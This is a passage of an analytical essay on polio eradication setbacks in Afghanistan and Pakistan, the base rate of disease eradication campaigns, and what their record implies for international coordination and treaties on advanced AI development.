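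In Afghanistan the main dispute is over house-to-house vaccination. In 2018 the Taliban banned it in areas they held, partly from fear that vaccinators were gathering intelligence for air strikes. After the Taliban took over the country in 2021, vaccination teams regained access to many areas, but in the south they still work from mosques and other fixed sites. Parents have to bring their children, and the teams cannot check which ones stayed at home. In March 2026 WHO was still urging the authorities to explore house-to-house vaccination, according to KabulNow (2026).

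Female vaccinators matter to polio campaigns because custom often prevents male vaccinators from entering homes. Rukhshana Media's *Taliban ban women from polio vaccination campaigns* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 the Taliban barred female vaccinators in at least four provinces, including Kabul and Herat, and told them to nominate male relatives as replacements.

WHO attributes the concentration of polio transmission in southern Afghanistan to the ban on house-to-house vaccination and the shortage of female vaccinators. Afghan officials blame the rise in cases on refugees returning from Pakistan. Mass returns do bring in children with no vaccination records, and the virus crosses the border in both directions. But Pakistan's cases were falling while Afghanistan's rose, and the geography fits WHO's explanation better, since six of the seven cases that Xinhua's *Afghanistan records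 7 new polio cases, raising 2026 total to 32* (2026) describes were in the southern provinces of Kandahar and Helmand.

### Cases and money in 2026

The figures for 2018 to 2025 in this table come from WHO's *Polio Global update*. The 2026 figures combine WHO's count for Afghanistan with Pakistan's own count.

| Year | Pakistan | Afghanistan | Elsewhere | Total wild cases | Other detections, mostly in sewage |
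|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 | 21 | 0 | 33 | 224 |
| 2019 | 147 | 29 | 0 | 176 | 468 |
| 2020 | 84 | 56 | 0 | 140 | 504 |
| 2021 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 66 |
| 2022 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 30 | 63 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 189 |
| 2024 | 74 | 25 | 0 | 99 | 772 |
| 2025 | 31 | 21 | 0 | 52 | 760 |
| 2026, to early December | 12 | 50 | 0 | 62 | 180 (to 11 August) |

Wild polio cases rose from six in 2021, when eradication seemed close, to 99 in 2024. Sewage tests gave some warning. Detections of the virus tripled in 2023 while cases fell, although laboratories also tested more sites over the period, which may account for some of the increase.

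Published totals for 2026 differ widely because the count rose so fast. WHO's emergency committee used a figure of 29 cases when it met in September, while the Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) gave 48 in late October. Nearly all the increase was in Afghanistan, where confirmed cases rose from 25 on 13 September (Xinhua, *Afghanistan launches nationwide polio vaccination targeting 12.7 mln children*, 2026) to 42 on 23 October (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Afghanistan's count reached 50 in early November. On 4 December Pakistan announced its twelfth case, from a district where insecurity had kept vaccinators from reaching some children (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026*, 2026).

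Confirmation is also slow. GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) for 7 October included the case of a child whose paralysis had begun on 4 August. The total of 62 is therefore likely to grow even after the year ends, and it already exceeds the total for 2025.

Vaccine-derived virus now paralyses more children than wild virus does. *Polio update from around the world* (2025) reports 463 vaccine-derived cases in 2024, more than four times the wild total. *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan* (Bukhari, 2026) reports 151 cases of vaccine-derived type 2 in 13 countries by late October 2025, down from 182 a year earlier. In September 2026, WHO's African region announced that detections had fallen by a third and that five outbreaks were over (Paul, 2026, *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says*). But the Democratic Republic of the Congo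 had 64 type 2 cases by early October, compared with seven in all of 2025, and by late November GPEI had recorded 20 cases of vaccine-derived type 1 in South Sudan.

GPEI cut its 2026 budget by 30 per cent after the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom reduced foreign aid. Geo News' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%* reports that support for lower-risk areas would shrink. The malaria programme was similarly hurt when American payments stopped in 1963, though GPEI has more donors to turn to. Rotary Belux's *Polio vaccination campaign* reports that donors pledged $1.9 billion at a meeting in Abu Dhabi in December 2025. Bukhari still gave a shortfall of $2.2 billion against the $6.9 billion that the strategy to 2029 requires, but that figure comes from a WHO report whose case counts stop in October, so it may well predate the pledges.

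### Should the world settle for control?

By 2006, some veterans of smallpox eradication thought the polio campaign should change its goal. Isao Arita had run WHO's smallpox programme after Henderson, and Frank Fenner had chaired the commission that certified its success. With Miyuki Nakane, they published *Is Polio Eradication Realistic?*, which concluded that it probably was not. The campaign had already lasted longer than the intensified smallpox programme. Most infections went unnoticed, the remaining virus was in crowded or insecure places, and the vaccine itself was causing outbreaks. They proposed "effective control", in which countries would keep cases low through routine vaccination and stop trying to eliminate every case.

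Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens replied in *Eradication versus control for poliomyelitis* (2007) that eradicating polio would cost less than controlling it and result in fewer cases, even if finishing eradication took several billion dollars more. They modelled transmission in northern India and then compared policies for low-income countries over 20 years. Relying on routine vaccination alone would cost about $3.5 billion and leave roughly 200,000 people paralysed every year. Holding cases to about 1,500 a year would require repeated campaigns and cost about $10 billion.

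They also described how a campaign's success can undermine it. As cases fall, preventing each further case costs more, so funders cut back. Immunity then drops, an outbreak follows, and the world has to pay again for progress it had already made. They advised vaccinating more intensively near the end, when it looks least worthwhile.

India's experience supports the case for eradication. It was the most densely populated and in some ways the most difficult place left, and it reached zero cases by intensifying its campaigns. Nigeria followed, which Arita and his colleagues would hardly have expected given the state of the country in 2006. The years since 2016 are also evidence against low-cost control, because paralysis returned quickly when immunity to one type of the virus lapsed.

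Arita and his colleagues were right about the larger forecast, however, because polio is still not eradicated twenty years later. The economic case against them holds only if eradication is technically achievable, a condition Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens stated openly. It also depends on countries being able to stop using the oral vaccine safely afterwards, and the 2016 withdrawal was the first large trial of whether they could.

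For now, the world has something close to the more expensive form of control. GPEI's $6.9 billion for 2022 to 2029 is about $860 million a year. After inflation and discounting, that is of the same order as the $10 billion option, and it has kept wild and vaccine-derived cases together well below 1,500 a year. Abandoning eradication would therefore save little unless countries also accepted more paralysis. Keeping the goal is worthwhile only if the campaign achieves it, and neither paper offers a way to estimate how likely that is in southern Afghanistan.

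## What the record of eradication campaigns says about coordination on AI

### Who applies the smallpox example to AI

When the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated, it told governments that they had "demonstrated how nations working together in a common cause may further human progress" (reproduced in Think Global Health's *Smallpox Biosecurity in a New Era of Technology*). The World Economic Forum's *At the height of the Cold War, the US and Soviet Union* (2016) later applied this general lesson to environmental damage. The CSIS study of smallpox is part of a joint project with the Brookings Institution on how the United States and China could work together.

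Foege, the doctor who compared ring vaccination to firefighting, and Mark Rosenberg, who also worked on the campaign, drew nine lessons from it in *Let's be good ancestors and learn these public health lessons*. Rosenberg and Foege (2023) advise leaders to build coalitions, mobilise political will, evaluate their work continuously and avoid certainty. They think this may help against global warming, nuclear war, new infections and "artificial intelligence which gets out of hand". Their advice is about how to run a joint effort, and they do not estimate its chances of success.

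In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Thomas Greminger (2026), who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, lists the spread of infectious disease among the shared threats that rival states have tackled together, though he does not name a particular campaign. He thinks the United States and China could do the same with extreme AI risks.

Some people concerned with AI safety draw a lesson from how close the smallpox campaign came to failing. Many senior health officials in the 1960s thought eradication was unrealistic, and the campaign went ahead because people with limited authority kept pressing for it. On this view, nobody should assume that someone better placed is already dealing with AI.

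The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave its 2020 award to Foege and Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister who proposed smallpox eradication in 1958. But its *Future Of Life Award 2020* (2020) applies their example to covid and pressing global problems in general, without mentioning AI.

Nobody appears to have used the malaria and polio campaigns as a formal base rate for AI. A base rate is the share of comparable past attempts that succeeded, which forecasters use as a starting estimate for a new attempt. One could easily argue that because the world has tried to eradicate seven human diseases and succeeded once, anyone judging an equally ambitious joint effort on AI should start from a low estimate.

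### Counting the campaigns

One success in seven is 14 per cent, but that figure counts the unfinished campaigns against Guinea worm and polio as failures. Guinea worm may be close to eradication. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports ten human cases in 2025, the fewest ever, and WHO's *Progress against neglected tropical diseases requires sustained action* (2026) repeated the figure in November. The remaining difficulty is that the worm also infects animals, and the yellow fever campaign failed because that disease also had an animal source.

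Leaving out both unfinished campaigns raises the success rate to one in five. Excluding polio is too generous, however, because the campaign is 26 years past its first deadline. Low case numbers do not show that eradication is near, either. *Political and Governance Lessons from Eradicating Polio* (Matlin, Told and Piper, 2019) described the polio initiative as "on the brink of success" in the same year that wild cases rose from 33 to 176.

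Forecasters also have to decide which cases are comparable, a choice known as the reference-class problem. If animal diseases count, rinderpest, a cattle disease that international agencies declared eradicated in 2011, is a second success. If the question is how well governments cooperate, the hookworm and yellow fever campaigns should arguably be excluded, because a private foundation led them.

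Laplace's rule gives a simple way to see how much so few cases can settle. After s successes in n attempts, it puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds at

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, independent of the others, and that before any evidence every value from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The same assumptions give a range that has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true success rate.

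| Cases counted | Successes | Simple share | Laplace's rule | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven human diseases | 1 of 7 | 14% | 22% | 5–47% |
| Finished human campaigns | 1 of 5 | 20% | 29% | 6–58% |
| All seven plus rinderpest | 2 of 8 | 25% | 30% | 10–55% |
| Finished campaigns plus rinderpest | 2 of 6 | 33% | 38% | 13–66% |
| Finished human campaigns led by WHO | 1 of 3 | 33% | 40% | 10–75% |
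| All seven, if Guinea worm and polio succeed | 3 of 7 | 43% | 44% | 19–71% |

The estimate doubles from the top row to the bottom, but each range is wider than that difference. The record is evidence against the view that eradication campaigns nearly always succeed, but it isn't enough to tell a success rate of 10% from one of 40%.

### What a forecaster would have said in 1966

In May 1966, when the World Health Assembly considered an intensified campaign against smallpox, nobody had eradicated a human disease. The efforts against hookworm, yellow fever and yaws had failed, and the malaria programme was in serious difficulty. If malaria is counted as a fourth failure, Laplace's rule gives smallpox a one in six chance of being eradicated.

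In 1953, governments turned down a proposal to eradicate smallpox, which the British delegate thought too vast and complicated. Two years later they adopted malaria eradication almost without dissent, although it was far more expensive and much less likely to work. By the early 1960s, WHO headquarters had 28 professional staff working on malaria eradication and one medical officer working on smallpox.

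The 1966 vote was on WHO's whole budget for the following year, including $2.4 million for smallpox. The budget needed a two-thirds majority, or 58 of the 86 votes cast, and received 60. It would have failed if three supporters had voted against it. The Assembly had already rejected two smaller budgets. France, backed by the Soviet Union, had proposed one with about $1 million for smallpox, and the United States had proposed one with $1.4 million. The United States and the Soviet Union are now remembered for cooperating on smallpox, but both had argued for spending less on it. A defeat might have meant a smaller campaign rather than none, but even the larger sum left little to spare. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* reports that WHO's regular budget seldom gave the campaign more than $2.4 million a year after inflation.

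WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, told his regional directors privately that he doubted eradication was feasible. Accounts differ on how far he acted on those doubts. Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, note that Henderson remembered Candau working behind the scenes to derail the programme, while Arita, Henderson's successor, remembered him defending its goal that January. Bhattacharya and Campani also find that delegates agreed on expanding the programme and argued mainly about how to pay for it.

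Forecasters had better evidence about smallpox eradication than the base rate, which put the odds at five to one against. Its success does not discredit the use of base rates, since an outcome with a one-in-six chance should happen about one time in six. But smallpox had no animal host, there was a vaccine that withstood heat, and the disease had been disappearing from one country after another. It was endemic in 59 countries and territories in 1959 and in only 31 by early 1967, though WHO did not then know the full extent of the progress. Zhdanov had argued from such facts in 1958, and he was right that smallpox was a much easier target than malaria.

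The campaigns were not independent of each other, as Laplace's rule requires. The smallpox plan differed from the malaria plan in three ways that its planners thought important:

- It set out principles that each country could adapt, where the malaria programme had prescribed a method in detail.
- Countries were to start reporting cases at the outset, so that the reports could guide the work. The malaria plan had left the intensive search for cases until after the spraying.
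- It called for continuing research. Senior WHO officials objected, believing, as they had with malaria, that scientists already knew enough.

The failure of the malaria programme therefore made success against smallpox more likely, although it also led a disappointed UNICEF to refuse to support the smallpox campaign. Later planners did not always learn as well. According to a 2016 Project Syndicate article on the polio initiative, lessons known by the 1980s "went unheeded for too long", including the need to deal with remote reservoirs of infection and to keep immunity high everywhere.

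### Which failures were failures of coordination

The success rate of eradication campaigns is informative about AI only if the campaigns failed for reasons that would also apply to AI, and several of those reasons would not. Spraying could not stop malaria in much of tropical Africa, however well governments cooperated. Monkeys would have kept yellow fever going even if all governments had cooperated fully. Governments withdrew the type 2 polio vaccine almost in unison in 2016, but the plan still failed because its forecasts were wrong.

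Other setbacks came from participants who stopped doing their part. The United States ended its payments for malaria in 1963, Kano suspended polio vaccination for eleven months, and the Taliban still restrict house-to-house campaigns. These were failures of coordination if the word means that everyone necessary keeps contributing until the work is finished, but not if it only means agreeing on a goal, which governments did for both diseases. An AI agreement would need the first kind of coordination.

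The list of seven also leaves out every campaign that governments declined to start, such as the smallpox campaign proposed in 1953, so it cannot show how often governments refuse to act together, which is the present obstacle with AI. Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, thinks rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only after a crisis makes inaction too harmful, and that foresight alone has rarely produced lasting agreements. Malaria, smallpox and polio were already killing or paralysing people every year when governments decided to fight them, whereas an agreement to prevent an AI catastrophe would have to come before the first one.

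Arms control may be a better comparison for AI because it also requires rivals to give up something they think could make them stronger. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the most dangerous AI development, uses arms control rather than eradication as his model in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). Counting arms control treaties would produce a different base rate, though people would also disagree about which treaties to include.

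### Incentives in eradication and in AI

Eradication is a weakest-link good in Barrett's scheme. In a 2016 essay, AI Impacts assumed that governments would control AI's development and placed AI in two other categories. It classed avoiding a race as mutual restraint, because countries would have to refrain from seizing an advantage, and the technical work of making AI safe as a single best effort, because one group's discovery could protect everyone.

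Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, also find weakest-link elements in AI safety. Unsafe development in one country could endanger all the others, much as an undetected outbreak can. They therefore suggest basic safety capabilities and monitoring wherever people build or use AI. They add that developers might move to countries with lighter rules.

With either a weakest-link good or mutual restraint, one participant can spoil the result for everyone, but the two differ in what that participant stands to gain. The payoffs below are invented, and each goes to one of two countries.

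| | It eliminates the disease | It leaves the disease | It pauses AI | It continues AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other country does its part | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| The other country does not | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the disease, a country that expects the other to act does best by acting too, because it receives 3 instead of 1, so it needs only assurance that the other will act. With AI, a country does better by continuing no matter what the other does. Both therefore continue and receive 1 each, when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Blomquist and colleagues see in states' reluctance to spend on safety while rivals pursue an advantage. Donald Trump described the same incentive in remarks that Greminger quotes: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period."

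Supporters of a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at every mental task, reject the 4 in the table. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls developing superintelligence "a race to suicide" and predicts that leaders who understood this would sincerely keep a treaty.

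Their argument depends on how likely leaders think a catastrophe is. Suppose that continuing alone is worth 4 if all goes well and −10 if it ends in catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is q. The expected payoff is then

4 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 4 − 14q

This is less than the 3 from a joint pause when q is above one in fourteen, or about 7 per cent. A leader who puts the risk above that would rather pause if the rival does, which makes the problem one of assurance, as with the disease, while a leader who puts it lower would carry on. Different payoffs would change the threshold, but leaders would still have to agree that the danger was serious. Eradication offers little guidance on reaching that agreement, because governments did not doubt that smallpox or polio was harmful.

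Incentives did not always favour eradication either. No country profits from having polio, but militant commanders in Pakistan used a vaccination ban to protest against drone strikes. In general, though, incentives favoured eradication more than they favour coordination on AI.

Coordination on AI has the advantage of needing fewer participants than polio eradication. Polio vaccinators have to reach nearly every district, including places that no government fully controls, whereas a small number of companies in a few countries build the most advanced AI. If an agreement needed two countries to comply, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of doing so, both would comply 64 per cent of the time. If it needed 100 countries, each with a 99 per cent chance, all of them would comply only 37 per cent of the time.

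### What people now propose for AI

MIRI's draft treaty is designed to make use of those small numbers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times as many operations.

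Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors could locate the chips and check how they are used. The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Detecting that research is harder and would require interviews and whistleblowers.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next competitor caught up. The halt must therefore eventually cover every country, although the leading powers could put pressure on the rest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

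The treaty would also have to last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. In public health terms, this is control rather than eradication, because the measures must continue. Even an agreement with a 95 per cent chance of surviving each year would have only a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty years. Malaria is more relevant here than smallpox. Countries that had suppressed malaria often lost their gains when money or attention lapsed, and mosquitoes meanwhile became resistant to the insecticide. An AI treaty's limits would also weaken over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same number of operations.

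In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. Competitors have agreed on a principle of restraint, but they are not bound to follow it when doing so would mean losing their lead.

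A threshold also has to measure the right thing. Ceylon met the malaria programme's test for ending spraying, but the test relied on the number of cases, which did not show how quickly the disease could return.
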